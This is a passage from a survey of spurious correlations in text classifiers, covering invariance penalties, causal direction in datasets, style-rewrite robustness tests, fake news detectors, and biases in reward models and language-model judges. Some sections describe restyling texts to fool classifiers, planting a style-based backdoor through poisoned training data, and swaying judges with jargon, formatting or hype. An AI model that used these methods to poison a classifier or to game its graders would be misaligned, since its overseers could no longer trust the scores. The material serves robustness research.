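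This requires a record of Z for each training text, but not pairs of texts that differ only in Z. Feder and colleagues note that such records may be even harder to obtain than rewritten texts. They also show how the task determines which penalty to use. A doctor reaches a diagnosis before writing the medical record, so a classifier that should ignore a hospital's writing style needs the conditional penalty. Content moderators judge a post after reading it, so a classifier trained on their judgments needs the marginal penalty.

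*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score a chatbot's responses. These models can learn to favour long responses regardless of quality. The researchers derive the marginal condition from a causal graph in which people read the responses before stating their preferences. They sort the responses into bins by length and penalise differences in scores between the bins. They also test a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to the responses people chose and those they rejected.

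### Why meeting the condition does not prove invariance

Every invariant classifier meets the right condition, but so do many others, because the condition restricts only the distribution of scores and not how each text's score responds to a change in style. Suppose a classifier labels plain reviews of comedies and jargon-heavy reviews of dramas positive, and all other reviews negative. If comedies make up half of the reviews for every combination of verdict and jargon level, then half of the jargon-heavy reviews and half of the plain ones get a positive prediction. The predictions are statistically independent of jargon, even among reviews with the same verdict, yet adding or removing jargon flips every prediction. A more useful classifier could follow this rule only for ambiguous reviews and still meet the condition.

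Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a yes-or-no prediction changes when Z changes. In their simplest example, where the positive rate is 50% for both values of Z, the share of predictions that stay the same when Z changes could be anything from 0% to 100%.

They also prove that for almost all causal models with discrete variables (in the mathematical sense of "almost all"), a function can be exactly invariant only if Z influences none of its inputs. If a fondness for jargon changed every sentence a reviewer wrote, the only invariant classifier would usually be one that gave every review the same score. They leave open which realistic models might be exceptions. In practice, developers can probably achieve only approximate invariance.

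Veitch and colleagues acknowledge the gap and give two more reasons for it. The graph may omit a common cause, or the training data may lack some values of Z. An attacker who uses more jargon than any professional supplies a value of Z that the training data lacks.

### What invariance does for accuracy elsewhere

Invariance can also help under confounding shift, where the relationship between the confounder and the label changes between training and use. Veitch and colleagues consider shifts in which the distribution of the confounder or the rule for selecting texts may change, but the causal graph and the overall share of each label stay the same. They prove that with anti-causal labels, among invariant classifiers, the one with the lowest loss on the training data also has the lowest loss on the new data.

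When the label causes the text, labels still produce the same content in different places. If P(content | label) and P(label) stay the same, so does P(label | content), which is all the invariant classifier uses. When the text causes the label, the association must also be purely spurious, and if the correlation comes from a confounder, the effects of the text and the confounder on the label must be additive. Otherwise the same content could imply different labels in different places.

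The best invariant classifier can perform worse than a classifier that isn't invariant. Suppose "overexposed" appears only when a reviewer both uses jargon and dislikes the film. The word then reliably signals a negative verdict everywhere, but an invariant classifier must ignore it because it would disappear if the reviewer avoided jargon. When the association is purely spurious, an invariant classifier loses no such information. The paper proves that in this case, if each value of Z occurs with more than one label, the invariant classifier has the best worst-case performance across all the permitted shifts.

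### Experiments with matched and mismatched penalties

Veitch and colleagues tested whether the penalty has to match the causal graph by training BERT on several datasets with each penalty at a range of strengths.

They first used an artificial cue. They took 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, kept the first twenty tokens of each, and attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the". The suffix was Z, and the label was whether the rating was at least four stars. They then chose a subset in which label and suffix matched only 30% of the time. For the stress test, they swapped the suffixes. The conditional penalty, which fits this anti-causal data, reduced the share of predictions that changed to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for the marginal penalty.

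A strong marginal penalty could also make predictions stable, but with very low accuracy on ordinary reviews. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because with half of the labels positive and a 30% match, a classifier that met the marginal condition exactly would mislabel at least 20% of the reviews.

Two further experiments used sentiment as Z, counting reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive. For causal data, the classifier predicted whether a review had received many helpful votes, and the researchers created confounding by setting different thresholds for positive and negative reviews. For anti-causal data, the classifier predicted whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", and the researchers created the correlation by selecting reviews. They then replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa.

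In both cases, the matching penalty made the predicted probabilities less sensitive to the swap. But the marginal penalty made the classifier *more* sensitive to it on the anti-causal data. Someone who chose the wrong penalty could therefore worsen the weakness they were trying to remove.

The researchers also measured accuracy as the correlation changed. In training, sentiment and label matched 30% of the time. When they matched 80% of the time, the classifier trained on the causal data without a penalty did worse than random guessing. The matching penalty gave the best worst-case accuracy on both kinds of data, but somewhat lower accuracy on reviews like those in training.

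The last test used a naturally occurring cue, negation words, which are correlated with contradictions in MNLI. The people who wrote the dataset's sentences received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the data are anti-causal. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and cue the model handles worst, and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the classifier gave every pair the same label and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

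These results are good evidence that the penalty should match the graph when the graph is known. In most of the tests, though, the researchers had created the correlation, so they knew its source. The stress tests also made fixed changes to the texts instead of searching for the most damaging ones, so they don't show how well the classifiers would withstand an attacker.

### Do opinions cause reviews, or reviews opinions?

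Developers who use an existing dataset have to work out the causal direction from how people collected it. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) suggests checking whether the text or the label came first, and whether people produced the second from the first. It classes review sentiment as anti-causal because the author's feeling leads to the text. The direction can differ between datasets for the same task. Intent labels, for example, are anti-causal if authors state their intent before writing, but causal if other people infer it from the finished text.

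The researchers also give independent evidence that the direction of causation matters. In theory, adding unlabelled texts to the training data should help when labels cause texts, but not when texts cause labels. They reviewed more than 100 published results and found them consistent with this prediction.

Star ratings may not fit this classification so neatly. In *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, Lyu and Jin (2023) distinguish three ways a sentiment label can come about, of which only the first is anti-causal. The reviewer may choose a rating and then justify it, the reviewer may describe the experience first and then decide on a rating, or an outside annotator may infer the reviewer's rating from the text.

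Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to work out whether the text or the rating came first in existing reviews. They used the peak-end rule from psychology, according to which people's quick judgements of an experience depend mostly on its most intense moment and its end. If the rating was close to the average sentiment of all the sentences, they inferred that the text came first. If it was closer to the average sentiment of the most extreme sentence and the last one, they inferred that the rating came first.

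For example, one review gave a casino bar four stars. Its five sentences had an average sentiment of 3.9 on a five-point scale. The most extreme sentence scored 4.67 and the last scored 1.60, and those two averaged about 3.1. The rating was closer to the average of all five sentences, so the method classed the review as text first. It put 56% of 34,851 Yelp reviews in that category, along with 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews.

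This is weak evidence about what the reviewers did. The method assigns every review to whichever average is closer, so it could split the reviews fairly evenly even if neither average was related to the order of events. The researchers had no way to ask the reviewers. They argue that their categories are plausible because language models performed better with prompts that described the matching process, but the pattern was uneven. GPT-4 did better when told that the rating came first, both on the reviews in that category (an F1 score of 76.8 against 72.5) and on the others (58.6 against 54.2).

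Some reviewers may well choose their stars before writing the review and others afterward. In that case, neither the marginal nor the conditional condition necessarily holds for the whole dataset.

### No single condition fits every dataset

In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove that no single penalty is safe for every dataset. They consider an irrelevant attribute that is unrelated to the label, or that correlates with it because the label causes the attribute, because the two share a cause, or because of selection. For each of these four cases, they list the independence conditions that the relevant content satisfies. No condition appears on all four lists, so a method that always enforces the same one must fail on some dataset.

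Their main graphs assume that content causes the label. If the label causes the content instead, the conditional penalty is right for all three sources of correlation, which agrees with the first line of Veitch and colleagues' theorem. So when film reviewers choose their ratings before writing, the conditional penalty is right whether confounding or selection made jargon a sign of a negative verdict. When the labels come from readers, the right penalty depends on which of the two produced the correlation.

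Kaur and colleagues tested the effect of choosing the wrong independence condition on photographs of toys, in which lighting correlated with the type of toy during training but not in the test. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 65.5%. Requiring independence from lighting among toys with the same label and from the same data source, which was the correct condition, raised accuracy to 85.4%. The wrong condition, which left out the label, raised it to only 76.2%. Strengthening the penalty that enforced the condition brought accuracy below 40% with the wrong condition, but accuracy stayed steady with the correct one. The researchers tuned the penalty's strength on images that resembled the test set, which developers facing an unknown shift would not have.

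Data can help choose between graphs. A simple test shows whether an attribute correlates with the label at all. Kaur and colleagues describe further tests that use data from several sources and can distinguish selection from confounding and from an effect of the label on the attribute. These tests work only if all the relevant attributes are recorded, all the correlated ones are of the same type, and the relevant content has the same distribution in every source. If one website covers better films than another, the last assumption fails and the data can't distinguish the three explanations.

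The choice then depends on knowing how people produced the data. Kaur and colleagues treat negation words in MNLI as an effect of the label, because the writers knew the label before they wrote. They treat mentions of demographic groups in CivilComments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels, as confounded. The second judgement is more debatable because it relies on an expectation that the data contain biases rather than on a known procedure.

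Feder and colleagues expect any causal graph of text to be incomplete and think unobserved confounding is probably ubiquitous in language. For film reviews, a developer would at least want to know who wrote each review, whether the rating came before the text, and which reviews the site had removed, but the text and star ratings alone do not contain that information.

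## What happens to predictions when someone changes the style?

Veitch and colleagues tested their classifiers by swapping suffixes and adjectives. Rewriting a whole text in another style is a larger change, and language models have made it easy. If accuracy then falls, the classifier may have learned a link between style and label. But the rewriting may also have changed what the text says, or produced text unlike anything in the training data. Researchers can distinguish these explanations most easily when they put the link into the training data themselves.

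### A planted link between style and rating

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) start from a version of the jargon example in which formal language goes with low ratings in beer reviews. They knew of no dataset that varied writing style on purpose, so they made one from Yelp reviews rated one to five stars. They instructed a language model, Llama 2 70B, to rewrite each review in either formal or casual language while keeping the meaning.

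Reviews with more stars were more likely to be rewritten in a formal style rather than a casual one. The chance was 0% for one star, 25% for two, 50% for three, 75% for four and 100% for five. BERT, trained on 4,500 rewritten reviews, had an accuracy of 0.608 on a test set with the same link between style and rating. Its accuracy was 0.415 on a test set that reversed the link, so that every one-star review was formal and every five-star review was casual. When the two styles imitated Shakespeare and Hemingway instead, accuracy fell from 0.604 to 0.333. Random guessing would give 0.2, so BERT was still using content as well.

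The researchers then weakened the link in the training data by multiplying each chance of a formal rewrite (or a Shakespeare imitation) by 0.8 or 0.6. They kept the link at full strength in the test sets.

| Strength of link in training | Formal or casual, same link | Formal or casual, reversed | Shakespeare or Hemingway, same link | Shakespeare or Hemingway, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.608 | 0.415 | 0.604 | 0.333 |
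| 0.8 | 0.607 | 0.511 | 0.594 | 0.477 |
| 0.6 | 0.595 | 0.554 | 0.597 | 0.524 |

Accuracy on the reversed reviews rose from 0.415 to 0.554 although only the training data had changed. Odd phrasing or altered opinions in the test reviews can't explain that rise, so much of the original loss must come from the link BERT had learned between formality and rating. When that link was at full strength, the training data contained no formal one-star reviews and no casual five-star reviews, and these make up 40% of the reversed test set. Making one in five of the five-star training reviews casual, with smaller changes at two to four stars, halved the loss and barely lowered ordinary accuracy.

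The evidence that the rewritten reviews kept their ratings is weaker. GPT-4 rated how similar the attitudes in the original and rewritten reviews were, on a scale where 4 means 75% similar and 5 means 100%. The average scores were 4.10 for formal rewrites, 4.12 for Shakespeare and 5.00 for Hemingway. On a five-star scale, a slightly milder tone could turn a two-star review into a three-star one. Zhou and colleagues also checked a sample by hand and acknowledge that the correct labels for middling reviews may have changed.

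BERT's accuracy fell more on Go Emotions, where it had to identify one of four emotions in a text. It dropped from 0.891 to 0.302 when the link between emotion and formality was reversed, and from 0.737 to 0.187 when the link between emotion and author style was reversed. The larger drop is consistent with Marty and colleagues' account, in which models rely more on shortcuts when the dataset is small, since Go Emotions had only 1,619 training texts. But the two tasks also differ in other ways.

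Larger models were not consistently more robust. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and measured macro F1, the F1 score averaged over the labels. When the link between formality and Yelp ratings reversed, Llama 2 7B lost 0.03, Llama 2 13B lost 0.10, BERT lost 0.22 and the newer Llama 3 8B lost 0.25. On Go Emotions, all three Llama models lost more than 0.3. The researchers suggest that better models may be more sensitive to subtle cues and therefore more likely to rely on them.

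They also tested methods designed to resist spurious cues, including A2R, which bases its prediction on selected sentences. A2R's F1 fell only from 0.505 to 0.501 when the cue was an added sentence naming a country or city. When the cue was formality, F1 fell from 0.511 to 0.191, a larger loss than BERT's. Selecting sentences can exclude an irrelevant one, but it can't remove formality, which affects every sentence in a review. Fawkes and Evans' theorem on exact invariance suggests the same difficulty.

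### Restyling as an attack

Style transfer means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) describes research from 2021 that used it to attack classifiers, on the reasoning that style is irrelevant to many tasks. An attacker can restyle a text so that an existing classifier mislabels it. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by adding texts in a distinctive style to the training data, all with the same label. This creates a spurious correlation, so the classifier tends to give that label to any text in that style.

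Style cues can be as simple as sentence length. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) describes an attack that exploited this cue against a BERT-based classifier.

Restyling a text without changing its sentiment label is difficult because tone is part of how people express an opinion. For example, a compliment may stop being one when rewritten sarcastically. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that uncontrolled style transfer changed the true labels of some sentences, which would make an attack look stronger than it was.

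Fake news is a better test in this respect, since a false claim stays false in sober prose. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024) tested 13 detectors on PolitiFact (political news), GossipCop (celebrity news) and LUN (reliable articles, satire, hoaxes and propaganda). GPT-3.5 rewrote the fake test articles in the style of CNN and the real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. The table gives F1 scores in percent for three of the detectors before and after the rewriting.

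| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on each dataset | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5, without such training | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, without such training | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 whether each article was real without training them on these training sets, so the models can't have learned a link between style and label there. Their performance may have dropped because they had learned from other text that tabloids are less reliable than CNN, or because the rewriting changed the articles' content.

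The test is also harsher than a realistic attack. Someone spreading fake news would want it to look like CNN, but would have no reason to make real news look like a tabloid. Wu and colleagues' results with other outlets suggest that restyling the real news caused much of the drop in RoBERTa's score. When *The New York Times* replaced CNN as the model for the fake articles, the score on LUN barely changed, from 52.5 to 53.6. When *The Sun* replaced the *National Enquirer* as the model for the real ones, it rose to 68.3, recovering more than half of the original 30-point loss.

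Rewriting a real article as tabloid news may also add exaggerations or invented details, in which case "fake" might be the right answer. To check that content survived, the researchers had GPT-3.5 extract an article's central claim and judge whether another version supported it. GPT-3.5 found support in 86% to 89% of comparisons, but the researchers checked only articles rewritten in an objective tone, not the CNN and tabloid versions used in the attack. Even an objective rewrite can change a claim. One article reports photos of a president's daughter smoking marijuana at a concert, and in GPT-3.5's version she is "allegedly" smoking it.

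### Training a detector on restyled news

SheepDog, the detector that Wu and colleagues propose, learns from several versions of each article. GPT-3.5 rewrites every training article once in a sober tone ("neutral" or "objective and professional") and once in a lurid one ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering"). Training then minimises

L = L_news + L_style + L_attr.

L_news is the ordinary loss on the original article. L_style measures how far the predictions for the two rewrites are from the prediction for the original, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. L_attr measures how well the detector predicts which of four faults, such as a lack of credible sources, GPT-3.5 found in each fake article.

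Veitch and colleagues' penalties compare groups of different texts, whereas L_style compares versions of the same article and so discourages changes in individual predictions. But someone has to produce those versions, and any change in content between them trains the detector to ignore something it should use.

On the restyled articles, SheepDog scored 85.6 on LUN, compared with 52.5 for RoBERTa, the model it builds on. The gains were smaller on PolitiFact (81.0 against 76.2) and GossipCop (74.5 against 71.0). Nearly all of the improvement came from the rewritten training articles. Removing them lowered SheepDog's LUN score to 53.3, while removing the four faults lowered it only to 84.8. SheepDog still scored 81.9 on LUN when Llama 2 wrote the training versions and GPT-3.5 wrote the attacks, so it wasn't just recognising GPT-3.5's prose.

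SheepDog also outperformed RoBERTa on unaltered LUN articles, scoring 93.0 to RoBERTa's 82.1. Wu and colleagues point out that LUN's training and test articles come from different websites. A detector that learns the habits of particular publishers therefore does worse on the test articles. The publisher is plausibly a confounder, like the hospital in the medical records example. On PolitiFact and GossipCop, which didn't separate publishers this way, SheepDog did about as well on unaltered articles as the best other detectors.

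SheepDog uses only four tones, which the researchers chose in advance. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, automate the search for rewrites that confuse the detector. Their method, AdStyle, shows a language model earlier rewriting instructions and the detector's results on each, then asks for a new instruction that would lower the detector's performance. In each of ten rounds, AdStyle generates 30 instructions and tests them on 30 training articles. It keeps three that confuse the detector, differ from one another and, as judged by a language model, preserve the meaning. It then rewrites the training articles with those three instructions and trains the detector on the rewritten versions. The instructions soon became stranger than any in SheepDog, such as one for "a cryptic and enigmatic tone".

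Park and colleagues measure performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake article as more likely to be fake than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. They rewrote PolitiFact articles in the styles of four news outlets. An ordinary detector's AUC fell from 0.936 on the original articles to an average of 0.855 on the restyled ones, where SheepDog averaged 0.901 and AdStyle 0.940. GPT-3.5 wrote both these attacks and the versions used in training. When Gemini Pro wrote the attacks instead, AdStyle's average fell to 0.912, still above SheepDog's 0.890.

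AdStyle favours instructions that bring the detector's AUC close to 0.5 and avoids those that push it far below, on the assumption that a rewrite that reverses the detector's predictions has disrupted the content. But changing only the style could also reverse the predictions of a detector that relied heavily on style, like the jargon-only classifier in the film archive. AdStyle may therefore leave out some of the most useful training examples.

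In an additional test, Park and colleagues asked a language model to summarise the articles without any instructions about style. The ordinary detector's AUC fell to 0.852, about the same as under restyling. This suggests that much of the loss on PolitiFact may come from rewriting in general, and not from imitating a particular outlet, though the comparison isn't exact because summaries leave out information.

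GPT-4, given no training examples, had an AUC of 0.782 on the original PolitiFact articles and between 0.602 and 0.713 on the restyled ones, depending on the outlet. GPT-4 and the other models in these fake news experiments are now old.

### Sentence patterns as cues

More recent language models can also infer a sentence's topic from its grammatical pattern. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) defines a syntactic template as a recurring sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" share a template, and a model that had learned to associate it with geography answered "France" to both.

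In one study, researchers trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on pairs of related items from Wikipedia, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. Each kind of relation had its own sentence template. The one for countries was "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". At test time, the researchers put some pairs into a template from another subject area. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the expected answer 92% of the time with the usual template and 51% with one from another area. The 13-billion-parameter model's rate fell further, from 94% to 40%.

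Replacing key words with antonyms had little effect as long as the template stayed the same. The 7-billion-parameter model still gave the expected answer 90% of the time, even though the sentence's meaning had changed. Paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change the template, reduced this to 75%.

The expected answer isn't always the only reasonable one. Shaib and colleagues made every template neutral so that its words would not reveal the subject area, so the template may be the only clue to the intended relation. If a model is told only that Paris has an established relationship with something, "France" is one of many true answers. A model that has always seen that template with genres has some reason to answer differently. The experiment shows that models learn sentence patterns as cues, but not all of the drop from 92% to 51% reflects mistakes.

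The researchers then looked for the same weakness in models they hadn't trained. One task was classifying the sentiment of tweets from Sentiment140. They varied the wording of the instructions but not the tweets. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, OLMo-2 7B had an accuracy of 0.85 with templates they counted as familiar and 0.48 with the others. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.00 and 0.44, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36.

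These gaps are difficult to interpret because of how the researchers sorted the templates. They couldn't see exactly what each model had learned from, so they counted a template as familiar for a given tweet if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a near-synonym too, so some gap would appear even without a link between syntax and subject. The figures for GPT-4o-mini are also all close to multiples of an eighth or a ninth, which suggests very few test cases.

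Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o speculative, since they don't know whether its training data included the relevant tasks, and they did not test reasoning models. They found that sentence patterns can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request.

The Sentiment140 results suggest that developers can get different answers from the same model by wording the task differently. They don't describe an attack on a sentiment classifier in the usual sense, because an attacker who can write only the tweet can't change the instructions.

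### Jargon, length and hedging in reward models

A model that chooses the better of two answers is in effect a classifier with the labels "first" and "second". Developers use reward models this way to train chatbots, so a weakness in the reward model can affect how a chatbot writes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as factual accuracy, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting, which only correlate with people's preferences.

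Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five such features, including jargon. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". A language model added the feature to an answer, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewritten versions so that the effects of rewriting itself would mostly cancel out. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

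Four reward models differed from the majority of these people on more than half of the jargon pairs, because the models ranked the answer with jargon higher much more often than people did. For answers formatted as lists, they differed on only about 15% of pairs. People like lists too, so formatting can be more relevant than the division into causal and spurious attributes suggests. Adding jargon also changes the true label here, since an answer full of unnecessary technical terms may really be worse, but the reward models often wrongly scored it as better.

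The training data may explain this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four models, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. In ordinary answers, jargon may come with expertise or detail, which people value, but inserting it into an existing answer adds neither.

But an imbalance of 54.4% is small, and the researchers didn't show that it caused the models' preference. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated with being chosen at +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models on extra pairs in which the altered answer was always worse, the average rate of disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

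Attempts to remove a bias can also reverse it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems. They then had a language model lengthen the correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer models chose it less often, and sometimes preferred a shorter wrong answer. The newer models' developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for length, which Fein and colleagues argue can create the opposite bias.

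Hedging had a large effect on all five. When the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A hedge tells the reader how confident the writer is, so it isn't purely stylistic, but it doesn't make a correct answer wrong.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a list of numbers, or vector, h. They averaged the vectors of answers with the cue, subtracted the average for answers without it, and scaled the difference to length one to get a direction p. They then replaced h with h − (p · h)p, which removes the part of h that lies along p. This reduced the effects of answer length and hedging and did not significantly lower accuracy on a general test of reward models.

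Removing one direction did not work as well for another bias, in which reward models favour or penalise answers that resemble the writing of particular language models. Such a style probably consists of many features that also correlate with quality, so much of it remains after one direction is removed. Formality and a professional reviewer's prose may be more like this case than like length.

### Formatting and hype in model judges

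Many developers now use general-purpose language models to grade text. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five such models on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold type. The bias score is the share of times a model preferred Markdown minus the share it preferred prose. It was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

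Readers may find Markdown easier to follow, in which case preferring it isn't an error. To check, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. With so few pairs, chance could explain the difference between 57% and 73%, but not the difference between 57% and 97%.

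The models differed more on length. Llama 3.3 preferred longer answers (+0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12). Padding a text would help it with Llama but hurt it slightly with Claude, so an attacker would need to know which model is grading.

A judge can also give a weak text a good score because it is full of confident claims. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 600 research ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each idea in several styles, including verbose, overconfident and visionary ones. It also wrote versions with less substance or flawed logic, and combined some of these with the persuasive styles. The judges scored a plainly written strong idea above a weak one in persuasive language only 55.4% of the time.

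The judges were poor at recognising substance even when style didn't conflict with it, giving the better version a higher score in only 50.4% of comparisons. Ties counted as failures, so the judges weren't necessarily guessing, but hype can't fully explain the 55.4%.

Ji and colleagues then added a module that gives the judges a description of a text's style and an instruction not to reward rhetoric. This made the judges much better at ranking ideas by substance, and the strong idea now beat the persuasive weak one 89.9% of the time. But style still affected their scores almost as much as before, with the average difference between a restyled idea and its neutral paraphrase falling only from 0.566 to 0.501. Someone competing against ideas of similar quality could still gain from choosing the right style.

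### Which losses come from a learned link

The Yelp experiment best isolates a learned style cue, because BERT's accuracy on the reversed reviews depended on how strongly style was linked to star rating in its training data. It doesn't contain a confounder, since the star rating itself determined how likely each style was. But a classifier is trained only on texts and labels, so it could learn the same cue from confounded data. The link was artificial, so the experiment can't show how strong such links are in real reviews. Shaib and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment also used an artificial link, but its expected answers are less certain.

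LUN and the reward models' training data are closer to natural confounding. In LUN, the publisher plausibly influences both style and reliability, and in the reward models' data, expertise may influence both jargon and answer quality. The researchers didn't measure how much these factors affected the models' behaviour. Adding rewritten examples to the training data helped in both cases, but it would also have helped if it only made the models less sensitive to rewriting in general.

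The PolitiFact and GossipCop attacks, the tests of GPT-4o and the comparisons of model judges show only that changing the style or wording changes the output. In most of them, it is unknown how style and label were correlated in the models' training data. None of the experiments combines a recorded, naturally occurring confounder, edits that change only the style, and human confirmation that the label stayed the same.

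## How can one find the cues a classifier relies on?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose a cue and then tested models on it. Someone who runs a classifier first has to find the cue among thousands of words and other features. For each feature, they need to know whether it correlates with the label in the data, whether the label should depend on it, and whether their model uses it. In the film archive, jargon correlates with a negative verdict and "excellent" with a positive one, but only "excellent" should affect the prediction. Knowing this is not enough to tell whether a given model uses either feature.

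### Which words correlate with the label?

Counting is enough to find correlations. Suppose n texts contain a word, and a share p̂ of them have a certain label. If the word had no connection with the label, we would expect the share to be p₀. The statistic

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

measures how far the observed share is from p₀, given how much it would vary by chance. In the film archive, 68.7% of the 380 reviews with jargon are negative, compared with 51% of all reviews, so z is about 6.9. If only 38 reviews had jargon and the percentages were the same, z would be about 2.2, which chance could easily produce for some words if someone tested thousands of them.

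Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, applied this test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Even with a threshold made stricter to account for testing 28,000 words, a very large number of words correlated with a label. Earlier searches had ranked words by p̂ alone, which favours words with extreme percentages, such as "nobody". The z-test also found common words with small imbalances, such as "for" and "to", which correlate with the neutral label.

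Gardner and colleagues argue that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They call a task a competency problem if each feature by itself leaves all the labels equally likely. They accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants accurate predictions about film reviews, but they want to test whether a machine understands how sentences express sentiment.

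They also model how such correlations arise. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative texts, but whoever collects the data rejects a negative text containing it with probability r. Then 1/(2 − r) of the remaining texts with "amazing" are positive, or two thirds if r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove this selection bias and only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

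### Correlation without effect, and effect without correlation

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show why a correlation alone doesn't reveal whether a feature is a problem. Each sentence names a food, then has a linking phrase and a description, as in "The pizza / was not / too greasy". The sentiment depends only on the linking phrase and the description. The grammar produces foods and sentiments with these probabilities:

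| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, compared with 20% of those about sushi. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment. The food correlates with the label without affecting it, as jargon does in the film archive.

The z-test can also miss a word that affects the label. Suppose half of the positive sentences are like "the pizza was delicious" and half like "the pizza was not greasy", while half of the negative ones are like "the pizza was greasy" and half like "the pizza was not delicious". "Not" and "delicious" are then equally common in positive and negative sentences, so the z-test would flag neither word, even though adding "not" to "the pizza was delicious" reverses its sentiment.

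This second case requires a perfect balance that real language is unlikely to have. If people use negation in only 10% of both positive and negative sentences, 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, even if whoever collected them introduced no bias. A larger grammar would require even more of these balances. Almost every word in real text will therefore correlate with the label to some extent, and in a large enough dataset the z-test will flag even harmless correlations.

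Eisenstein concludes that deciding which correlations matter requires knowledge of the task. The link between pizza and praise could reverse among people who prefer sushi, but "delicious" will probably keep its meaning. Eisenstein recommends looking for features that correlate with the label but that, under a plausible causal model, could be changed without changing the label. This is the condition under which counterfactual invariance is a sensible goal.

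### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Some features should affect a prediction without deciding it alone. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes such features with two probabilities from research on causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in a text with both the feature and a given label, the label would change if something else that fits the context replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text that has neither the feature nor the label would produce the label. Both are averages over the contexts in which the feature might appear.

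In film reviews, the word "Titanic" has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency for a positive label. Reviews that mention it may be mostly positive because the film was popular, but replacing the title rarely changes the reviewer's opinion. When the task is to judge whether two sentences contradict each other, "not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency. "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But adding "not" to another pair of sentences often wouldn't create a contradiction.

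Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious if its probability of sufficiency is below 1, and acknowledge that this definition may cover every feature in language. Their distinction between irrelevant features, such as "Titanic", and necessary ones, such as "not", is more useful. Film jargon can include both, since "tracking shot" is neutral and "overexposed" is a complaint.

A model can still rely too much on a necessary feature. The people who wrote MNLI's sentences often produced contradictions by negating the first sentence. The correlation between "not" and contradictions therefore comes partly from these writers' habits and partly from what "not" means.

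### Why the two kinds need different tests

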